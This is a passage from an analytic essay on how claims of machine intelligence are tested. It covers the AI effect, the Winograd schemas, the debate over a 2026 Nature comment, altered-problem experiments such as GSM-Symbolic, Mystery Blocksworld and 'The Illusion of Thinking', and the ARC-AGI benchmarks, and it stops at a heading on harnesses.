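After the rematch, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted he had told his students that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. He also noted how many people were rushing to deny that Deep Blue was really intelligent. He used Hofstadter's comparison for the opposite purpose, arguing that an airplane really does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings. The two men disagreed mainly about whether "thinking" refers to what a system achieves or how it does so, and hardly at all about how Deep Blue worked.

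### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2011 as an alternative to Turing's game that would be harder to pass by trickery. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an example decades earlier. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and a program that relies only on which words tend to occur together should do little better, because the two sentences have nearly the same words.

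Levesque set out the test more fully in 2012 with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They considered claiming that anything that answered such questions correctly, without picking up hints from the wording, would almost certainly be thinking. They settled for the weaker claim that its behavior would count as a sign of thought in a person. They also expected that a large collection of English text might not help a program much.

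At a Winograd Schema Challenge competition in 2016, the best program scored 58%, and the prize required 90%. By 2019 language models had passed 90%, after training on huge amounts of text and then on many similar problems. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Gary Marcus and two colleagues reviewed this history and accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had common sense.

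### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. People usually sum it up as "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Hofstadter's 1979 book made famous as Tesler's Theorem. The computer scientist Larry Tesler writes in his *CV* that what he said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was making a point about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, while the usual version is a joke about a field of research.

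Another common line, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", is attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence, but the attribution seems to rest on other people's recollections. Turing described the effect much earlier. In 1950 he wrote that showing how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things would not impress many people, because they would think the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base".

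The AI effect is not always a mistake. Germans stopped crediting Clever Hans with arithmetic after Pfungst's tests, and they were right to. To tell whether a change of standard is reasonable, it helps to ask four questions about the person who made it:

1. Did they call the old criterion sufficient? If they never did, a pass doesn't oblige them to concede anything.
2. Is there evidence of a shortcut, apart from the fact that a machine passed?
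3. Did they state the new criterion before the next result came in?
4. Did their confidence shift at all?

Replacing a test that machines have passed with a harder one is fair if the new test is published before machines attempt it, as with the successive versions of the ARC puzzles. Since 2020, several skeptics have also published their criteria in advance.

### Honest and evasive revisions

Hofstadter does well on all four questions. He had treated chess as a sufficient test of thought, and he admitted his mistake. There was good evidence that Deep Blue used a shortcut. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, pointed out that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". Hofstadter named music and literature as his new criteria in 1996, decades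 before language models. The criteria were vague, because he said they required a soul and gave no threshold. His confidence shifted a little. In 2007 he said he would not have predicted that such a "boring" kind of program could beat the champion, and that progress was somewhat faster than he had expected.

Hofstadter's error about chess should still make him more cautious about his next criterion, which assumes that only a thinker could write a good novel. In the terms of the first section, he had put a shortcut-user's chance of passing the chess test near zero when it was near 100%.

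Davis was less even-handed, because he counted a human win as evidence for his view but decided beforehand that a human loss would not count against it. After Kasparov won in 1996, Davis took the match as proof that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. He added that the essential point would still hold even if a later program overcame that ability.

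The New York Times published an editorial on the question the day before the last game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 rematch with Deep Blue. According to MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, the newspaper suggested that human uniqueness might lie in creativity, intuition, consciousness or "even the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue". It proposed no way to test any of these and admitted that nobody knew whether they were beyond machines in the long run.

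Before any machine passed the Winograd schemas, their designers had come close to calling the test sufficient, but had made an exception for hints in the wording. Researchers later found such hints. In 2019 another team published a new test, WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems filtered to remove the easy hints. People scored 94% on it and the best model scored 79%. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested models on Winograd schemas without extra training on similar problems, and gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Under these conditions, popular models did no better than chance.

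So the skeptics had good reason to discount the 2019 scores, but their reasons don't automatically apply to later models. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, and anyone discounting that score needs evidence of a shortcut in GPT-4. The designers also expected that large amounts of text might not help much. That turned out to be wrong, which should have made them somewhat less confident about what models can't learn from text.

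### Failed forecasts and looser definitions

Proponents have changed their standards too. Simon predicted that chess would take ten years, and it took forty. He admitted in 1996 that he had been wrong, explaining that he had expected programs to succeed through selectivity, a sense of where to look, and had not foreseen the role of brute force. He had once helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking, but when a very different program came close to the title, he still counted what it did as thinking because it discarded useless moves without examining them all. That definition may be defensible, but under it any computer that narrows its search thinks to some degree, so a program no longer had to win at chess to show that it could think.

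Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* observes that such predictions had not come true within three generations. A missed deadline counts against the forecaster's theory of what reasoning requires, but it doesn't show that machines can't reason. Turing's forecast for his game was also about 25 years too early, if success means fooling people as well as GPT-4.5 did. He thought about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, but LLaMa-3.1, which also passed, has 405 billion adjustable values, each taking up several digits.

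Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has had both strict and loose definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* declared that AI had already achieved the key property, generality. It compared the models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for many purposes. A model can be general in this sense and still do most jobs badly, so the claim did not mean that AI had met OpenAI's definition.

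The definition of AGI can have financial consequences. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and the panel's decision affects Microsoft's rights to the technology. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

### The *Nature* comment and its critics

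In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), also accuses skeptics of retreating each time machines succeed, a pattern known as the AI effect. It uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that people infer intelligence in each other from behavior alone and should judge machines the same way.

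They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in writing for their university. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be too much, since few humans reach it.

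The charge of retreating is fair against a person who names a criterion and drops it without evidence that the machine used a shortcut, but not against skeptics as a group, since new objections can come from new critics. The three tiers also do poorly on the question about timing, because Chen and colleagues published them after models had reached the first two. Chen and colleagues don't require the third, so no later result could count against their position.

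Several replies concern the definition. The philosopher Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that it uses human abilities as the standard, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias toward humans. They argue that Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Story suggests that controlling a body may be one of the cognitive tasks that humans do, in which case leaving it out changes the definition. Will Conner thought Chen and colleagues dealt with autonomy too quickly. They say that an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent, but he wanted an argument against the view that general intelligence includes forming and pursuing new goals. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to asking whether machines have human-level intelligence, which it calls a "grab bag of abilities", because the answer can be yes for some abilities and no for others.

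Tim Maudlin repeated Block's lookup table argument, but he also made a point about evidence. He argued that we know a human brain produced a person's good answers, whereas engineers built the machine to produce such answers. He compared this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough unless you know that people have been making convincing fakes. This is a sound reason to demand harder tests of machines than of people. It doesn't support his further view that no output, however good, could be enough, unless a lookup table or something like it could produce that output.

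Edward Feser rejects the comment more completely in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", and too broad in any case. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner call pyrite gold. He takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another. He argues that computers can only simulate this, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians, who only simulate magic, however good their tricks are, because their methods are entirely ordinary.

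Feser has not retreated, since he never accepted a behavioral criterion. The problem is that he uses behavior only as evidence against machine understanding. He writes that AI programs can often be "tripped up", revealing that they don't understand what they are saying. If developers fix the problem, he counts the result as a more convincing simulation. The comparison with gold also weakens his case, because a chemist has a test that can tell gold from pyrite. Feser offers no such test for intelligence, and relies on knowing in advance that a computer's methods are of the wrong kind.

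Some critics gave better material for a test because they disagreed about the cause of a specific failure. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one cited the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew it well but placed the labels almost at random, such as "ear" on a foot. The critic blamed the models' lack of experience of the world. Another commenter, also skeptical of human-level claims, blamed the way developers had attached image software to language models, and expected models to pass this test within one to three years. Neither said what he would conclude if models labeled the possum correctly.

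## Experiments that alter familiar problems

A researcher who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can alter a problem the model already solves and check whether it still gets the right answer. The researcher can change details that should make no difference to a reasoner, such as names, numbers, or an irrelevant sentence. The researcher can also change a rule but keep the method of solution the same, such as by switching arithmetic from base 10 to base 9. In both cases, a model that has learned the method should score about as well as before, while one that depends on resemblance to its training data should score worse.

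### Word problems with an irrelevant clause

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If x is Friday's number and y is Saturday's, the total is 3x + y, so a researcher can write as many versions of the problem as she likes. If Sofia picks 30 and then 41, the answer is 131. If the original problem also mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, the answer is still 190, because size doesn't affect the count. But OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

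The kiwi problem comes from a study at Apple by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, turned each into a template and generated 50 versions of it with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses that did matter, and versions with one clause that didn't. These are the scores of five of their 25 models, in percent:

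| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The new names and numbers give this little support. They barely affected the best models, and the researchers concede that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that some critics prefer. The researchers also emphasize how much scores varied among the 50 sets of questions. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points for a model with a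 79% chance of getting each question right.

Adding the irrelevant clause hurt performance much more, even for o1-preview. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Putting eight solved versions of the question being asked in the prompt, none of which used the extra information, did not reliably fix the problem.

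Other clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. School problems seldom mention things for no reason, so some people would probably do the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics would not vary as the models do, but they didn't test any students.

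Changed quantities soon gave large models little trouble. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), GPT-4o scored 93% on GSM8K-style questions that altered a stated condition, but only 69% when it first had to infer an unstated quantity from what had originally happened. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 95% to 82%. The second kind of question requires an extra inference, so the gap may reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

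### Arithmetic in other bases

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, we start with 7 + 2, which is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, which gives 100. In base 10 the same sum gives 89. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but text on the internet contains far more addition in base 10.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks with a changed rule. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. In another, they worked with a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and in a third they judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Because a model might fail such a task only by ignoring the new rule, the researchers also asked easy questions that depended on the rule, such as which number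 follows a given one in base 9.

GPT-4 and the three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer. This conclusion is more moderate than the Apple study's and fits the scores better, because a model that only recited memorized answers would have had none for problems in base 9.

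Later models have done better on at least some problems of this type. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on small number puzzles in various bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them. The puzzles differed from Wu's additions, so this isn't a direct retest, but it shows that an unusual base is no longer enough to make a model fail.

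### Block-stacking in disguise

Kambhampati's group applied the same idea to planning. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The group's disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the vocabulary with misleading words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and a block that sits on another block "craves" it. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that the rules for what each action does stay the same, so only the verbal cues disappear. The new wording would not affect a conventional planning program.

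Early language models solved some ordinary Blocksworld problems but almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024 the group reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It was much better than the earlier models at both, but its performance still depended heavily on how the problems were worded.

Results from 2026 vary widely with the model and the test. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that models asked to plan directly solved 0% of problems whose vocabulary was misleading or gibberish. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the terms gradually, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with everything renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that broke the rules and more that were malformed, so part of the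 drop may come from trouble with the format.

The strongest models' scores fall much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks of eight types, some far harder than those in the original Blocksworld tests. They then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many tasks the models solved, and how many were solved by the best of the three conventional planners tested.

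| System | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | Random strings | 45 Blocksworld tasks, ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that it often recognized four of the eight disguised problem types, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. A skeptic could therefore attribute its success to recalling what it knew about the original problems. But the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on those four types and from 141 to 134 on the four it never identified. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more on those last four.

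In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as an abstract puzzle about graphs, with no towers or stacking. Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest possible plans for some very large problems, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks, whereas it solved ordinary Blocksworld problems with more than 100. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call this genuine reasoning about structure.

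Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They put two needed blocks in the same tower, which breaks the simple strategy of clearing and stacking one block at a time. Gemini solved as many problems as before, about 58%, but the share it solved in the fewest possible moves fell from 21% to 10%. It seems to have a good general strategy for the usual arrangement and a clumsier one for this arrangement.

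### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c changes to a b d, what does i j k change to? Most people say i j l. Hofstadter made such puzzles a standard way to study analogy, and his student Melanie Mitchell wrote a program to solve them. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. They concluded that the model had developed a capacity for analogy without being specifically trained for it.

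Mitchell and Martha Lewis suspected that GPT-3 was helped by the many alphabetical sequences in its training data. They scrambled the alphabet, or replaced it with symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. If the alphabet began q, d, m, h, then q d m would change to q d h. People still did well on the simple puzzles, but the scores of GPT-3 and its successors, including GPT-4, fell sharply. To check whether the models understood the new alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came next or before, and the models usually answered correctly.

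Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered that naming the next letter is easier than keeping track of positions throughout a puzzle. Language models were known to be bad at counting, and a system that counts badly may still be good at analogies. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests to other problems from the 2023 study, with mixed results. On harder letter strings, people and models both did poorly, with or without the scrambling. On puzzles with grids of digits, only one of two alterations hurt the models more than it hurt people. On analogies between stories, the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

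Each side's control ruled out one explanation but left another. The next-letter questions showed that the models had understood the new alphabet, but not that they could use it several times in a row. The code experiment showed that GPT-4 could find the rule and express it as a program, but a skeptic can object that the people had to count unaided. Both sides could have separated finding the rule from applying it by asking for the rule in words, as Beger and colleagues later did with grid puzzles. Still, both had tested people on the altered problems, so they were at least arguing about a measured gap between people and models.

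### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind changes only the size of the problem. In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the word-problem study, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same as they grow:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight.
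- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World is the stacking problem again, with more and more blocks.

The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning mode, and between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it came from. Each attempted every size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked the moves. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, all of them scored close to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the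 reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their limit on output length.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same problem size. This surprised the researchers because following a method should take much less work than devising one.

Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing, which would fit the view that models do best at what they have seen most. However, River Crossing also involves more choice at each step.

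### Objections and answers

The first reply to become well known was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Its human author says the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Lawsen argued that the models had run out of room or stopped early to avoid doing so. One model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 or 13 disks, but Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the models made illegal moves early on. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, which a lack of space can't explain, though it could explain an unfinished list.

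A related objection is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. If each move is right with probability p, a solution of m moves is right with probability p<sup>m</sup>. A model with p = 0.998 would solve five disks 94% of the time, eight disks 60%, ten disks 13% and eleven disks 2%. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it used the same method for every number of disks.

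So a sudden collapse is not by itself evidence against reasoning, but the failures came too early for a constant error rate to explain them. If errors typically begin around move 40, p is about 0.975, and the model should solve five disks less than half the time, but it nearly always did. The models' error rate must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed.

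Lawsen's most damaging point concerned River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures and included these cases in its graphs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases from the revised paper. They replied, correctly, that their conclusion did not depend on these cases, because most models already failed at three pairs.

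Other critics objected to the ban on tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, it failed with five pairs, and its answers sometimes described the solvable puzzle as "logically impossible". When it could run Python, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a four-person boat. It simulated its first plan, found an error, and switched to another plan. GPT-4o, with the same tools, submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error.

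Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for such puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little. They compared the test to a mathematics exam on which students must integrate by hand although software could do it. This is a strong reply to Lawsen, since the Tower of Hanoi program is a textbook example only a few lines long. It is weaker against Khan and colleagues, because recall alone doesn't explain how o4-mini detected and replaced its own bad plan. But Khan and colleagues reported a single case study, and checking one's work with a simulator is a different ability from executing a long procedure without help.

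### Retests on newer models

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested only the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, which avoided the disputed cases. The model made one move at a time and saw the result, so it no longer had to keep track of the disks. This did not raise the number of disks at which performance collapsed, which counts against the idea that the models failed only because they had to write the whole solution at once.

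Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They too report sharp drops once puzzles pass a certain size, often of more than 50%. They had expected a genuine reasoner to get worse gradually and a pattern-matcher abruptly. But the formula their paper gives for accumulating errors predicts an abrupt drop for a reasoner who makes occasional slips.

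In planning experiments, by contrast, Corrêa and colleagues found that several models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps. A model with a general inability to carry out long procedures could not have done this. But the 1,729-step plan was for a task about elevators, and models did best on types of task with repetitive actions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve every large puzzle in the Apple study.

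Bubeck, who blames the Apple results on a training quirk, told Quanta Magazine that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro are too old to test his claim. A test could use Tower of Hanoi with eight to ten disks and River Crossing with three to five pairs, with no tools, enough room for the answer, and a pass mark set in advance. A failure would refute Bubeck, while a pass would refute anyone who took the collapse for a permanent limit of reasoning models. A pass would not refute Kambhampati, who thinks that newer models have already pushed the limit further.

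### What a drop in scores means

An alteration can make a problem harder for everyone. People calculate more slowly and less accurately in base 9, for example. The model's drop in accuracy should therefore be compared with people's. If people go from 95% to 85% on an altered test and a model goes from 95% to 50%, the change in difficulty might account for 10 points of the model's loss and leave 35 to explain. The letter-string studies allow this comparison, but the Apple studies of word problems and puzzles don't, so the Apple studies' claims about what a real reasoner would do rest on intuition.

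Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought when the names were random strings, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of its failures may therefore reflect the limit rather than a lack of ability, though the longer chains also show that meaningful names had been helping it.

A score that doesn't drop rules out only the shortcuts that the alteration would have broken. A model that solves planning tasks whose words have been replaced with random strings isn't relying on the meanings of the words, but it could still be relying on a familiar structure. The altered problems may also have been in the model's training data, since the templates for the word problems have been available since 2024, and Mystery Blocksworld for longer. Corrêa and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new tasks, and researchers can also draw new random strings for every test.

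## Experiments with unfamiliar tasks

Some researchers go further than altering familiar problems and invent tasks whose rules the solver has to discover. François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, published the best-known collection in 2019. AI systems have since scored above 85% on all three versions of his test.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. People who play chess well are probably good at learning, since they weren't born knowing the game, but a chess program may have got all its skill from its programmers. Chollet thought the AI effect arose because people had mistaken a product of intelligence for intelligence itself. In his view, no single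 skill can demonstrate intelligence, and a test has to measure how well a system learns many new ones.

He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differed from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, the one that needed three examples is more intelligent than the one that needed three million.

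The definition doesn't mention reasoning or intermediate steps. A high score on Chollet's test is evidence of reasoning only if a system would be unlikely to work out so many new rules without it.

### How an ARC puzzle works

The original version of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle demonstrates a rule with a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three. The solver works out the rule, applies it to a new input, and has two attempts to produce the exact output. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting, which children typically have before age four.

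Here is a demonstration from one of the public puzzles, in which Y is a yellow cell and a dot is a black one.

```
Input      Output

Y . Y      Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. Y .      . Y . . . . . Y .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . Y . Y . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . Y . . . .
```

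A person might solve the puzzle like this:

1. The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, so it divides into nine blocks of the input's size.
2. Three of the blocks are exact copies of the input, and the other six are empty.
3. The copies are at the top left, top right and bottom middle, which is where the input has its yellow cells. The rule may be to replace each colored cell with a copy of the whole grid, and each black cell with an empty block.
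4. The other demonstrations have different colors in different places. The rule works for them too, so it isn't only about yellow.
5. The new input has six orange cells, so the answer contains six copies of it, in the matching blocks.

A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with 4 standing for yellow.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 18% that year in a test by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop. In December 2024, a preview of its successor, o3, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

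In his announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024), Chollet called o3's score a genuine breakthrough. He had thought that language models work by storing small programs, then fetching and applying them, and he said that this could not explain the score. He speculated that o3 searches possible chains of thought for one that solves the puzzle.

There were reasons to be cautious about o3's score of 87.5%. Programs that tried combinations of hand-written operations had solved about 20% of the private puzzles in 2020, and Chollet put the limit for such methods at about 50%. A program could therefore score higher on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning than the test's reputation suggested, though not as high as 87.5%. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. At the higher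 setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize later estimated that this cost $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. The difference matters if efficiency is the measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the puzzles combine more rules and take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. With software from the company Poetiq that made it check and refine its answers, it scored 54% at $31 a puzzle.

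In December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. The top score was 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, ran his system offline on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), so it could not have looked anything up. But the competitors built their systems for ARC puzzles, so by Chollet's definition some of the intelligence behind the scores belongs to the builders.

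| Version | Released | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two people completed each game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026, with OpenAI's settings) |

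### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a colored grid and can press a few keys or click the mouse, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned earlier.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a test of how often random play would succeed. The designers ran random players for up to a million steps. Their target was for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, though the easy first levels could be exceptions. This directly estimates how often one system without reasoning would pass, but it doesn't cover a model that has practiced on thousands of similar games.

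If people typically need *h* actions to complete a level and the machine takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, with a limited bonus for taking fewer actions than people. Taking twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. For example, if people need 10 actions for every level, and a machine takes 10 on each of the first two levels, takes 20 on each of the next two and fails the last, it scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%, despite completing four of the five levels. A machine with a very low score may therefore still have completed some levels.

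The human standard is also higher than it sounds, because ten people tried each game but the typical number of actions comes only from those who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Action counts also leave out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. They don't include the experience a model gained in training, or the thousands of moves it can consider in its chain of thought before making one.

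When the test launched, the best models scored 0.5% or less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, repeated attempts or checks on its answers.

### The dispute over harnesses

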